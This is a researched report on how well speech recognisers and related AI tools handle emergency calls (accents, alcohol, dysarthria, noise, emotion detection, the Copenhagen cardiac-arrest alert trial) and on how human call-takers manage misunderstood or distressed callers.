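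Models recognised Scottish speech much better in a test by the British bank NatWest than in the call-centre test. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) recorded 90 people asking questions about their spending. For most models, the error rates for the four accent groups were within about three percentage points of one another, and several models had their lowest error rate on the Scottish group. The results may differ from the call-centre test because NatWest's speakers worked from written prompts, and people often soften their accent when they read aloud.

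In one result from the bank, Qwen3-ASR's error rate for Scottish speakers rose from 11.4% on whole recordings to 22.2% when it received the sound in one-second pieces, to imitate a live conversation. The rates for the other groups stayed near 13%. This should worry anyone who buys a live system, because a phone system can't wait for the end of the call, and accuracy on complete recordings may hide such a failure.

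In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap in error rates between accents closes as models improve. They ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, and in each set compared a standard accent, American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers of English. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again in the last few releases.

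Picking the worst-recognised accent each time makes the gap look large, but a public service has to answer callers with that accent too. The paper's more practical finding is that error rates for standard American English stayed fairly steady from one release to the next, while those for other accents could jump. On one set of simple sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the Whisper model released before it. An emergency centre that changes its recogniser should therefore repeat its accent tests, even if the new model has better overall accuracy.

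### Short answers and plausible mistakes

Accents cause the most errors when a speech recogniser has little context. *CARB* (2026), a question-and-answer test, found that error rates rose with the strength of the accent, and that single-word answers had word error rates of 34% to 68%. Giving the recogniser the context of the answer reduced errors overall, especially for single words and stronger accents.

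But context also made the models more often replace an answer that didn't fit with one that did. This tradeoff is dangerous on an emergency line. If the system asks "Is he awake?" and treats "yes" as the likely answer because most patients are awake, the context that helps it recognize a mumbled "yes" could also make it transcribe a mumbled "no" as "yes".

Errors on accented speech can also be hard to spot afterwards. In the recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, Harrington and colleagues judged that 88.5% of the substituted words or phrases changed the meaning. Just over a quarter of all substitutions changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded like what the man had said, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The recogniser got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and the other times wrote words like "Brazil" and "profile", so getting a place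 name right once did not mean it would do so again. It also left out one stretch of about 50 words.

Having a person check the transcript is only a partial safeguard, because people who have read a plausible version tend to hear it in the recording. Harrington and colleagues report that in a pilot study, fewer than half the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns, even with good audio. Their own team, with years of phonetic training, missed errors in the first rounds of checking.

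### Training on the missing speech

Further training on the kind of speech a model handles badly reduces the gap, sometimes a great deal. The most striking example is Jamaican Patois, an English-based creole that differs from standard English in grammar, vocabulary and sound. Galbraith and colleagues cite a project that collected 42.58 hours of it. Whisper Large had a word error rate of 89% without training on these recordings, while a smaller Whisper model trained further on them had a rate of 30%.

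The project also fitted a formula for how the error rate falls as the model and the training data grow:

word error rate = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

M is the size of the model and D is the amount of training speech. Galbraith and colleagues take this to mean that more data helps more than a larger model, but the difference is small. Doubling the data multiplies the error rate by 2^(−0.269), or 0.83, a cut of 17%, while doubling the model's size cuts it by 16%. By the same formula, getting from 30% to 15% with data alone would take about 13 times as much speech.

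The gain is smaller on Scottish phone calls, which are much closer to the speech a public service receives. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues, 2025) used real calls to an advice charity in north-east Scotland and a housing association in the south-east. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 3.6% on studio recordings of people with British and Irish accents reading aloud, 33.6% on the charity's calls and 22.2% on the housing calls. Accent can't explain the whole difference, because the calls were also spontaneous, had worse audio and were full of specialist terms.

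About 47 hours of further training on each organisation's calls reduced the rates to 24.0% and 17.3%. Each trained model also did somewhat better than the original Whisper on the other organisation's calls. But the training introduced a few new mistakes. One model wrote "yes it is 9 in copenhagen" for "yes it is snowing in copenhagen", which the original had transcribed correctly. After retraining, someone needs to check for new errors as well as improvements.

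Synthetic speech is cheaper than real calls and avoids handling private conversations. According to *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, people who share an accent label vary a lot, and simplified synthetic versions may miss much of that variety. It therefore seems sensible to use synthetic voices for training and keep real ones for testing.

### What alcohol does to speech

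Speaking requires dozens of small, well-timed movements of the tongue, lips and jaw, and alcohol makes them slower and less exact. The tongue may not reach the position for a "t", or may slide back during an "s" so that it sounds more like "sh". In *Effects of Alcohol on the Speech of Alcoholics* (1972), 16 men read the same passage sober and at two levels of intoxication. When drunk, they took longer, left out words, added others and revised what they had just said.

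The review *Voice Stress Analysis* describes similar effects in later studies, but less agreement about pitch. One experiment found no significant change in average pitch at moderate or high doses, while another, with 11 men, found that pitch varied more. The review also covers recordings of the captain of the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that ran aground off Alaska in 1989. He spoke more slowly and made more errors an hour before and an hour after the accident than he had 33 hours before it.

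The slowness may help a recogniser, since hurried speech is hard to transcribe, but the system may cut a caller off during a pause. Revisions are a problem for whatever reads the transcript, because it has to pick the right house number from a sentence like "It's forty, no, fourteen Mill Lane".

The main resource for studying drunk speech is German. Schiel, Heinrich and Barfüsser's *Alcohol Language Corpus* describes recordings of 162 men and women, each recorded in a car both sober and intoxicated. According to the Institute of Phonetics and Speech Processing's *Speech Data* page, the volunteers drank beer or wine until they reached a level they had chosen, and staff took breath and blood samples immediately before recording. The recordings range from single digits read aloud to full conversation. The design is careful because it compares each person's drunk speech with their own sober speech.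 But people who choose their own limit under supervision probably get much less drunk than some callers.

Researchers have mostly used recordings of drunk people to detect drunkenness, and hardly at all to test whether recognisers can understand them. The little recent evidence on recognition is mixed. In one comparison of four recognisers, Vosk and a system named Caesar-R generally did worse on intoxicated speech than on sober speech, while Google's service and Whisper did better. The improvement doesn't show that drink makes people easier to understand, because it could also come from slower speech, or from practice if people read the same text a second time. Nobody seems to have published a test of a 2026 recogniser on very drunk callers over a phone line, so a buyer would have to run one.

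### Why slurring doesn't mean drunk

A system that has trouble understanding slurred speech shouldn't conclude that the caller is drunk. Sudden slurring is one of the best-known warning signs of a stroke, which can weaken the muscles of the face and tongue or damage the brain's control of them. A head injury can cause slurring, confusion and irritability, and so can low blood sugar, especially in people who take insulin. Doctors call slurred speech with a physical cause like these dysarthria, and its sound doesn't reveal the cause. A drunk caller may also have a head injury, perhaps from a fall.

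People are poor at judging drunkenness from a voice. In *Attention, sobriety checkpoint!*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2011) played samples from the German recordings to 79 listeners, who were right 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team's classifier scored 66.6%.

Much higher figures have been reported, but only under conditions unlike a call. *Scientists develop method to identify drunk individuals by analyzing their voice* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that a Canadian system was 98% accurate. Volunteers read a tongue-twister before drinking and again every hour for up to seven hours afterwards. An emergency service has no sober recording of the caller and can't begin by asking them to read a tongue-twister.

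Even a moderately good detector would label many sober callers drunk, because most callers are sober. Suppose 50 callers in 1,000 are drunk, and a detector correctly classifies two-thirds of the drunk callers and two-thirds of the sober ones. It will flag about 33 drunk callers and 317 sober ones, so roughly nine in ten of the people it flags will be sober. Some of them could be having a stroke, and the label might make the next person who handles the call respond less urgently. It is safer for the system to record that the caller's speech is slurred and leave the cause to someone who can ask when the slurring started.

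Slurred speech from illness can cause even more recognition errors than an unfamiliar accent. *EasyCall corpus* (2021) tested two commercial services on Italian speakers with dysarthria reading out commands, and one had a word error rate of 61.9%, compared with 6.55% for healthy speakers. Some of the errors matched what the speaker said. If someone can't pronounce "st" and says "top" for "stop", a recogniser that writes "top" has transcribed the sound correctly but got the command wrong.

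Recognition of impaired speech has improved since then. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, trained a public recogniser on recordings of people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and stroke. On a hidden test, it got 7.81% of characters wrong, compared with 15.26% for the organisers' baseline. Versions that worked live, with a typical delay of about 0.9 seconds, did nearly as well. Among new speakers, the training helped most with those whose speech an ordinary recogniser transcribed least accurately.

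Part of that accuracy came from familiar sentences. The error rate was 2.58% on sentences that had also appeared in training and 6.42% on new ones, a bigger effect than whether the speaker had appeared in training. Training on phrases that callers often use might take advantage of this. But most of these speakers have a lasting condition and agreed to be recorded. Someone in the first minutes of a stroke may also be confused or unable to find words, and training on coherent but poorly articulated sentences will not solve that. Published tests on speech slurred by low blood sugar or a recent head injury are even harder to find.

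### Several problems at once

A real caller may have an unfamiliar accent, be frightened, have had a few drinks and be standing beside a road. No published experiment seems to have measured the combined effect of these problems, and figures for each one alone don't show how large it would be.

On BERSt, Whisper turbo's error rate was 17.9% for neutral, unshouted speech with the phone near the body. Fear raised the average error rate by about 12 percentage points, shouting by about 14, and having the phone in another room by about 23. Adding those increases to 17.9% gives an estimate of 67% for frightened shouting with the phone in another room. But fear also multiplied the average error rate by about 1.5, shouting by about 1.6 and distance by about 2, and multiplying gives an estimate of 89%. Both estimates could be wrong, because shouting makes a distant voice louder at the phone and may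 partly cancel the effect of distance. Tuttösí and colleagues published the acoustic measurements for shouting at each distance, but not the error rates.

Haq and colleagues came closest to measuring a combination. They added noise, echo, competing voices or the effects of a phone line to their recordings of people with different accents. Averaged over models and accents, the word error rate was 6.0% on clean speech, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% on a simulated phone line and 20.0% with competing voices. Combining three moderate problems, a poor device, compression and a quieter voice, raised it to 28.6%.

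The errors also affected the commands the assistant produced, 21.9% of which were wrong in some detail even on clean speech. Sometimes "60" became "sixteen" or "six", and the assistant gave a confident answer about the wrong number of days. The published error rates for each accent average over all sound conditions, so they don't show whether noise raises error rates more for some accents than for others.

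Mansoor and colleagues found some evidence that noise makes names harder to recognize than other words. Much of the extra difficulty with names came from whispered messages and those recorded with a fan running. In quiet recordings, no system was clearly worse at names than at other words. A street name in an unfamiliar accent, whispered or spoken over noise, may therefore be harder to recognize than separate tests of accent and noise suggest.

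Distress may also change a caller's accent. Galbraith and colleagues argue that speaking standard English takes mental effort for many Caribbean people, and that they shift towards creole under acute stress. A caller who normally says "my grandmother collapsed" might then say "mi granmodda drop dung". If so, speech recognition would get worse when the caller most needs to be understood. The argument is plausible and draws on research into how bilingual people suppress one language while speaking another, but nobody has yet tested it on Caribbean emergency calls.

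In the one large study of alcohol and dialect, Schiel and Kisler (2014) examined 300,000 words from the German recordings and found that people used fewer dialect forms when drunk, not more as the researchers had expected. They suggest that the volunteers knew they were drunk and being monitored, and overcompensated. A drunk driver reporting a crash might do the same, but someone whose house is on fire is unlikely to be thinking about how they speak.

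## Speech recognition on real emergency calls

Only recordings of real calls can show how often a recogniser would fail on an emergency line, and few researchers have been able to get them.

Privacy is the main obstacle to research on real emergency calls. A recording usually contains a name, an address and details of someone's health, and the voice alone may identify the caller. Call-takers can't reasonably ask for consent to research during an emergency, so researchers depend on agreements with the emergency service. For *AI-based approach for transcribing and classifying unstructured emergency call data*, Costa, Pinna and colleagues (2023) studied calls to an ambulance service in southern Brazil, and every researcher and student on the project signed a non-disclosure agreement. For *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2021) worked under an agreement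 with a French medical call centre that stops them releasing the audio or even the emotion labels. Outsiders therefore can't test newer recognisers on the same calls, so published error rates reflect only the software available at the time.

Transcription is also slow, because a transcriber may have to replay a few seconds of sobbing many times to write down exactly what a distressed caller said. The Brazilian team had 182,273 recordings from 2019, but the labour of transcribing them limited its set of emergency calls to about 2,300.

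### Error rates on recorded calls

Costa and colleagues report some of the few published error rates for real emergency calls. Medical students sorted 10,010 recordings and found that only 2,326 were requests for emergency care. The team fine-tuned three open speech recognisers on 1,926 of those calls and tested them on 100 others. Wav2Vec 2.0 had the lowest word error rate at 42.1%, followed by WavLM at 55.2% and HuBERT at 60.0%.

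The students transcribed only the main part of each complaint, so the 100 test clips averaged about seven seconds each (0.19 hours in total), compared with 158 seconds for the average recording in the collection. The error rate therefore covers roughly the sentence in which the caller said what was wrong, and probably not the address or the rest of the conversation. Another program sorted complaints into four types and was right 73.9% of the time, but the team had chosen types that are easy to tell apart, such as traffic accidents and births.

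All three recognisers were trained mainly on English and adapted with only three hours of Brazilian calls. Harrington and colleagues report error rates for the best current systems of about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech, but those figures come from standard test sets, not emergency calls. A 2026 recogniser would almost certainly do better than 42% on the Brazilian clips, but it is unclear by how much, because results for current recognisers on recorded emergency calls are very hard to find. The closest recent evidence comes from the Scottish helpline and housing calls and the Chicago police radio, where Whisper large-v3 had error rates of about 22% to 51%.

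Missing words are a particular danger on the phone. *Using automated syllable counting to detect missing information in speech transcripts* (2022) compared human and machine transcripts of clinical telephone recordings, which weren't emergency calls. The human transcripts averaged 337 words and the machine transcripts 180. The average word error rate was 63%, compared with 24% on better recordings from an app. A transcript missing half its words can still read smoothly, so a person who sees only the text may not notice. Comparing syllable counts in the audio and the transcript, as the title proposes, could reveal the gap even if no one knows the right words.

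### Calls left out of the test

Many tests on real speech leave out the calls that would be hardest for a voice system. In the Brazilian sample, 14% of the recordings were silent, and the team removed them before testing. That makes sense for counting wrong words, but a live system would have to answer those calls, and a silent caller may be hiding or unable to speak.

Unintelligible speech creates a more basic problem, because if no human can work out what the caller said, there is no correct transcript to score the machine's against. Evaluators have little choice but to drop the passage. In an invented example, a service tests a recogniser on 1,000 calls of equal length, and its transcribers cannot make out 100 of them. The recogniser gets 15% of the words wrong in the other 900, so the service reports an error rate of 15%. If the recogniser would have got 80% wrong in the missing 100,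 the true rate is 21.5%, but nobody could measure that 80%. The average also hides which callers the errors affect most, since the missing callers are likely to include the most distressed.

Like the deletions from BERSt, these exclusions make a system look better than it is. A more honest report would include the number of excluded calls and what the system did with them.

Speech recognisers often have no way to mark speech as unintelligible. Srivastava and colleagues, who studied Chicago police radio, note that the vocabularies of two off-the-shelf recognisers, Whisper and NeMo, contain no label for it. The team's own models had one, but misapplying it was among their most common errors. So adding a label doesn't solve the problem unless the model also learns when to use it.

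### Symptoms in re-enacted conversations

*Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (Jin, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 speech recognisers on emergency medical conversations that volunteers read from scripts, not on real calls. The researchers wanted to help ambulance crews prepare while still on the road. They knew of no collection of complete, real conversations between crews and bystanders, so they wrote 40 conversations based on symptoms in US ambulance records. Four volunteers read each one aloud into three microphones (on a phone, a pair of smart glasses and a desk), producing 480 recordings.

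Some of the scripts are unlike anything a bystander would say. One includes "ards" (acute respiratory distress syndrome), which doctors diagnose in hospital. The error rates therefore don't measure how well the recognisers would do on a 911 call.

A recogniser's overall error rate was a poor guide to its error rate on symptoms. Google's medical recogniser and one built for ambulance crews did considerably better on the symptoms than on the conversations as a whole. Other transcripts were mostly right but got the symptoms wrong, including one that turned "shortness of breath" into "shown up of breath" and "ards" into "arts" while getting all the surrounding words right. Two sizes of Whisper had the lowest overall error rates, but a buyer would need to score the symptoms separately, as with the street names in San Francisco.

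Jin and colleagues also trained a language model to recover the symptoms from garbled transcripts. Given Whisper's output, it produced exactly the right symptoms 89% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. The 89% probably overstates its accuracy on new calls, because the garbled phrases used in training came from the same 480 recordings as the test and may have included many of the mistakes it had to correct. It might also turn a garbled phrase there into a familiar symptom that the caller never mentioned.

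### Emotion in French emergency calls

Software that judges emotion from the sound of a voice might still be useful when the transcript is bad. In 2021, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues trained the same neural network on two sets of recordings. One was the improvised part of IEMOCAP, with ten actors speaking English. The other was 440 real conversations with 485 callers to the French medical centre. For each set, the network had to choose among four emotions from sound alone. It was right 63% of the time on the actors and 45.6% on the real callers.

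Those percentages give each emotion equal weight, however common it is:

accuracy = (1/4) × Σ (segments of emotion i labelled correctly / all segments of emotion i)

Guessing would score 25%, so on real calls the network did better than chance but was still wrong more often than right.

Real emotion is probably harder to classify, but the 17-point drop also has other causes. The real segments lasted 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 for the actors, and a telephone line had removed the higher frequencies. The actors' categories were anger, sadness, happiness and neutral, while the callers' were anger, fear, neutral and a broad "positive" class that included relief. When the network only separated anger from neutral speech, the scores were much closer, at 81.1% and 76.9%.

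A buyer should worry more that accuracy at separating anger from neutral speech fell to 61.9% when the team trained the network on the actors and tested it on the callers. Guessing scores 50%. The change from English to French may explain part of the fall, but a product trained only on actors may still be close to useless on an emergency line.

Later results on the French calls look much better, but they come from a different test. In *Exploring Attention Mechanisms for Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2023), the same three researchers reached 75.4% from sound alone and 79.4% from sound and words together. They used equal numbers of segments for each emotion, chose fearful and neutral segments on which the human annotators had agreed, and filled out the anger category with segments from irritated staff. They also used transcripts typed by hand, so speech recognition errors couldn't affect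 the result. The system still missed more than a quarter of the fearful segments.

The team's papers also differ on how common fear is. In the 2021 selection, nearly 80% of callers' segments were neutral. *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations* (2023) lists 7,397 fearful segments and 7,329 neutral ones from callers at the same centre. The labelling or the selection must have changed in between, so better software can't explain all of the rise from 45.6%. In the 2023 paper, adding the previous turn in the conversation raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.7% for text but didn't help with sound.

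Detecting fear wouldn't reveal what the caller is afraid of. Galbraith and colleagues note that someone may sound equally stressed saying "my house is on fire" and "I lost my keys". They cite the 45.6% as a reason to use vocal distress only to bring a call to a person's attention. Still, the voice carries some information about urgency. ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table* (2024), a research summary from an international resuscitation committee, reports that cardiac arrest is more likely when the caller is emotional than when the caller is calm. It also describes a model that tried to detect cardiac arrest from the sound of callers' voices, using 820 calls from Rennes. Given one call with an arrest and one without, the model would score the arrest call higher about 75% of the time. That isn't reliable enough to act on alone, but it might add useful information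 to a transcript.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

The strongest evidence from real calls comes from Copenhagen, where researchers tested software designed to detect cardiac arrest during calls. Nurses and paramedics, whom the studies call dispatchers, answer the city's medical emergency calls. About 1% of the calls are about a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers miss roughly a quarter of those. When they miss one, nobody coaches the caller through chest compressions while the ambulance is on its way.

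The software came from Corti, a Danish company whose system is also used in Seattle. A neural network transcribes the conversation. A second program uses the whole transcript so far to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest, updates the estimate every second, and raises an alert when it passes a threshold. A program like this can draw on many words at once, so it can tolerate transcription errors that would make an address unusable.

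Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the software on 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, including 918 cardiac arrests, and compared its results with what the dispatchers had done. They tested it only on calls it hadn't been trained on.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 84.1% | 72.4% |
| Other calls correctly classed as not an arrest | 97.3% | 98.8% |
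| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

The software recognised 117 cardiac arrests that the dispatchers missed, while the dispatchers recognised only 10 that the software missed. Both missed another 136. The software also raised more false alarms, about 2,900 compared with 1,350 for the dispatchers.

The ten-second lead may partly reflect how the researchers measured recognition. They counted a dispatcher as having recognised an arrest when the dispatcher or caller mentioned it or the need for resuscitation or a defibrillator. A dispatcher who silently suspected an arrest and asked one more question to confirm it would therefore look slower than the software, which was counted as recognising an arrest as soon as its estimate crossed the threshold. The researchers also excluded 724 calls because the recording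 was damaged or the line dropped within ten seconds.

The software was working from conversations led by a trained person, so these results don't show that it could have handled the calls alone. Dispatchers had asked about breathing in 96% of the cardiac arrests that the software recognised. A voice system that answers the phone itself would have to ask those questions and understand the replies.

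A Swedish study, which ILCOR summarises, found a similar gain in speed but a smaller gain in the number of cardiac arrests recognised. In 851 arrests from 2018, the software took a median of 72 seconds to recognise an arrest and the dispatchers took 94. Over whole calls, the software recognised 86% of arrests and the dispatchers 84%. The software missed 38 arrests that dispatchers had recognised, so using its judgement in place of theirs would have meant missing some arrests and catching others that they missed.

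The software helps callers less when its speech recogniser can't understand them well. The Copenhagen software had trouble with dialects, accents and callers who didn't speak Danish (Hildt, 2025, *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*). ILCOR cites a study of the cardiac arrests that such software missed, which found a language barrier in 23%. In 28%, the caller had said that the patient was breathing normally, so even a perfect transcript might not have helped.

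### The randomised trial

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether a tool that recognises more arrests than dispatchers do would help them recognise more. The software monitored live calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to the end of 2019. When it suspected an arrest, a computer randomly either showed the alert on the dispatcher's screen or only recorded it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

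The centre received 226,130 calls, but the software processed only 169,049 of them because its servers were too small for the load and kept failing. The software raised alerts on 5,847 calls, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of those. After they excluded false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation, 654 confirmed cardiac arrests remained.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
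|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to the software's alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Average time to the dispatcher's recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of the differences in what dispatchers did was statistically significant. For recognition, the main outcome, the p-value was 0.15, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. Dispatchers who saw the alert were not significantly faster either. They recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who didn't see it.

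The software worked as well as it had on the old recordings. Across all the calls it processed, it recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5%.

### Why a better detector changed so little

The alerts could not have helped much, because the trial could only include calls in which the software suspected a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers recognised most of those anyway. Dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect recognition would have improved on that by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had planned for.

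The trial also doesn't prove that alerts are useless. A rough calculation from its numbers puts the true effect on recognition between 2 percentage points worse and 7 percentage points better. Dispatchers took calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts to recognise more arrests without them, which would hide some of the benefit.

Most of the software's alerts were wrong, which gave dispatchers little reason to trust them. As with the detector for drunk callers, the reason is rarity, in this case of cardiac arrests. The software raised a false alert on only 2.6% of calls without an arrest, but there were about 168,000 such calls, so it produced some 4,400 false alerts and only about 940 correct ones. This means 17.8% of its alerts were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. (Biesheuvel, Dongelmans and Elbers (2024), in *Artificial intelligence to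 advance acute and intensive care medicine*, mistakenly give the dispatchers' figure as 97.4%.) Biesheuvel and colleagues warn that staff who receive too many unhelpful warnings may start to miss important ones.

In 22 calls, the alert appeared for a real cardiac arrest and the dispatcher still didn't recognise it. Hildt notes that no study has examined why. She suggests poor training, lack of trust, the number of false alerts, and the lack of any explanation for the alerts. An alert that showed the caller's words, such as "he's making a snoring noise", would at least give the dispatcher something to check. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have trained the dispatchers more.

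If dispatchers had obeyed every alert across the two groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. About two-thirds of the false alerts were on calls that received the full emergency response anyway, but the rest would have required 1,519 more ambulance dispatches. That is 28 for each additional arrest recognised, or 2.7% more dispatches overall. This might be worthwhile in a city with spare ambulances, but elsewhere it could delay help for other people.

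Recognition is also only one step towards saving the patient. Even after recognising an arrest, dispatchers began resuscitation instructions in only about 70% of cases. An alert can't help a caller who can't reach the patient. The trial didn't test whether alerts improved survival, and an improvement would be surprising given how little they changed what dispatchers did.

No later trial of live alerts seems to have appeared. ILCOR's 2024 summary lists the Copenhagen trial as the only randomised one. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025), which reviews research up to October 2025, describes only that trial in its section on emergency calls and says it "further validated" real-time support. The trial did validate the software's ability to detect an arrest, but it found no significant improvement in dispatchers' recognition, the outcome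 it was designed to test.

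## What human call-takers do when they cannot understand a caller

Human call-takers also misjudge calls. The Copenhagen dispatchers missed about a quarter of cardiac arrests on calls they had led themselves, so a voice system that sometimes fails isn't necessarily worse than a person. A fair comparison must start with what trained people do when a call goes badly. Most of the evidence on this comes from call recordings and written procedures, and very little comes from experiments.

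### Open and narrow questions

Conversation analysts transcribe recorded talk, including pauses and interruptions, and study how each turn responds to the one before. In 1977, three founders of the field, Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks, described how people deal with trouble in hearing or understanding, a process they called repair. They ranked the ways a listener can start a repair by how precisely each one locates the trouble. Suppose a caller says "We're at fourteen Mill Lane" and a siren drowns out part of it.

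| Call-taker's response | What the caller has to do |
|---|---|
| "Sorry?" | Say everything again |
| "Which street?" | Give the street name |
| "Fourteen what?" | Give the street name, knowing that the number got through |
| "Fourteen Mill Lane?" | Say yes or no |

"Sorry?" is an open request, so the caller can't tell what the call-taker missed and may repeat the part that was already clear or say something different. The other three are narrow, and the last two also let the caller check what the call-taker heard.

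In 2015, Mark Dingemanse and colleagues compared how people ask for clarification in informal conversations in 12 languages. Someone asked about once every minute and a half, and listeners generally made the most specific request they could. Although the study covered chats among friends and family, a frightened caller is unlikely to find "What?" easier to answer than those speakers did.

A caller who is only half listening may say yes when the call-taker reads back a wrong address, so the narrowest question isn't always the safest. The man travelling from Pisa at eight didn't notice when the train service read back "Pisa Airport". Asking the caller to repeat the address takes longer, but it keeps them from just agreeing with a mistake.

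Heidi Kevoe-Feldman, who works with call-takers to study emergency calls, gives similar advice in BusinessGhana's *The simple words that save lives*, a reprint of a 2019 BBC article. A yes-or-no question is a quick way to find out whether someone is breathing. For something less clear-cut, such as the colour of the patient's face, the call-taker may have to suggest possible answers. They should offer at least three, because offering fewer can lead the caller to a wrong one.

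### The Dallas call

On 5 January 1984, a man in Dallas called for an ambulance for his stepmother, who was struggling to breathe. The conversation became an argument, and she died before help arrived. Whalen, Zimmerman and Whalen analysed this one call in detail in *When words fail* (1988).

The caller began by asking for an ambulance and giving the address. When the person who answered asked what the problem was, the caller said he didn't know, and that he wouldn't be calling if he did. He then had to start again with a nurse, because the Dallas fire department employed nurses to screen emergency calls.

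The nurse asked whether the address was a house or an apartment, and the caller, who had no way of knowing why it mattered, replied that it was "a home". BusinessGhana's article explains that the answer affects which stretcher the crew brings, since only the lighter kind can go up flights of stairs.

Next, the nurse asked to speak to the patient. He said the nurse couldn't, because his stepmother seemed incoherent. The nurse asked why, and he answered, "How the hell do I know?" The nurse told him off for cursing, and he called her questions stupid. By this point they were arguing about how to behave on the phone, while his stepmother could hardly breathe in the next room.

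According to an Associated Press report in The Hereford Brand (1984), the nurse repeatedly demanded to speak to the patient, and a fire captain also argued with the caller. BusinessGhana reports that the nurse eventually hung up and that paramedics set out 13 minutes later. The department fired the nurse, demoted the captain and suspended the screening programme.

Nobody on this call seems to have had much trouble hearing the words. The caller had given an address and reported a breathing problem, which Salt Lake City's fire surgeon thought justified a "Marine Corps response" of ambulance, fire engine and paramedics. Whalen and colleagues argue that the effect of words depends on where they come in a conversation and how the other person responds to them. The nurse was by then treating the caller as uncooperative, and so responded to the word "incoherent" with another question when an ambulance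 should have been sent.

The sociologist Tanya Stivers told the BBC that the nurse was trying to establish basic facts, while the caller heard her questions as a test he had to pass to get help. He was partly right, because the nurses' job was to decide which calls deserved an ambulance. Stout (1984), in *Priority Dispatching Vs. Call Screening*, written for an ambulance trade magazine a few months later, contrasts this with services that always send a fully equipped ambulance. Their dispatchers ask many of the same questions, but use the answers to brief the crew, give the caller first-aid instructions and decide who gets an ambulance first when there aren't enough. Stout had clients among those services, so he wasn't neutral, but the distinction is useful for anyone designing a voice system, because a caller who answers badly can be denied help when the questions come before the decision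 to send it.

According to BusinessGhana's article, it is now standard practice to tell callers that an ambulance is on its way and then continue with the questions, but this doesn't seem to happen reliably. For *Supporting Callers' Needs in Crisis*, Zhang, Bhadani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 253 people who had called 911 about a medical emergency, then held interviews and design workshops with smaller groups of past callers. One of the main complaints was not knowing what was happening with the dispatch.

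The Dallas call is unusual, but there are others like it. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported on a dispatcher who was certain that a woman with chest trouble and tingling arms was hyperventilating from anxiety. He refused to send an ambulance and at one point demanded that she come to the phone herself. *Misplaced Mistrust* analyses a 911 call in which the call-taker came to doubt a genuine caller, and finds that both contributed to the doubt as the call went on. Researchers and reporters choose calls like these because they went wrong, so these cases can show how calls fail but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

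### How upset callers are

Researchers have used the Emotional Content and Cooperation Score to rate how upset callers are, from 1 to 5. A caller who speaks as in normal conversation scores 1, and one who is anxious or upset but still cooperative scores 2 or 3. A caller who is yelling and not listening scores 4, and one who is hysterical and beyond control scores 5. In a study Jeff Clawson and Robert Sinclair published in 2001, the average scores in two North American services were only slightly above 1.

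In *Features of Emergency Medical System calls that facilitate or inhibit Emergency Medical Dispatcher recognition*, Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021) reviewed 32 studies of calls reporting a cardiac arrest. Four of the studies, from Taiwan, Finland and Sweden, found that these callers too were generally calm and cooperative. So a call-taker can usually ask questions and get answers, but callers who cooperate with a trained person won't necessarily cooperate with a machine.

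The answers may still be poor. In the Finnish study, relatives of the patient adequately described what had happened in 54% of cases, compared with 72% for unrelated callers.

A caller's distress can help or hinder the call-taker. In a Taiwanese study of 424 cardiac arrest calls, call-takers recognised the arrest most often when the caller scored 4 or 5, perhaps because they took the panic as a sign that something was badly wrong. Other studies in the review found that emotional callers left call-takers uncertain, and that calm callers could falsely reassure them. A voice system that treats a steady voice as a sign of safety would make the same mistake.

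Many call-takers learn a technique called repetitive persistence for callers who can't listen. The call-taker chooses one short instruction with a reason, such as "You need to calm down so we can help your baby," and repeats it in the same words and level tone until the caller takes it in. New wording would give a panicked caller something new to work out, and speaking louder would encourage them to shout back. The reason matters too. The Dallas nurse also repeated herself, but she repeated a demand that the caller couldn't meet.

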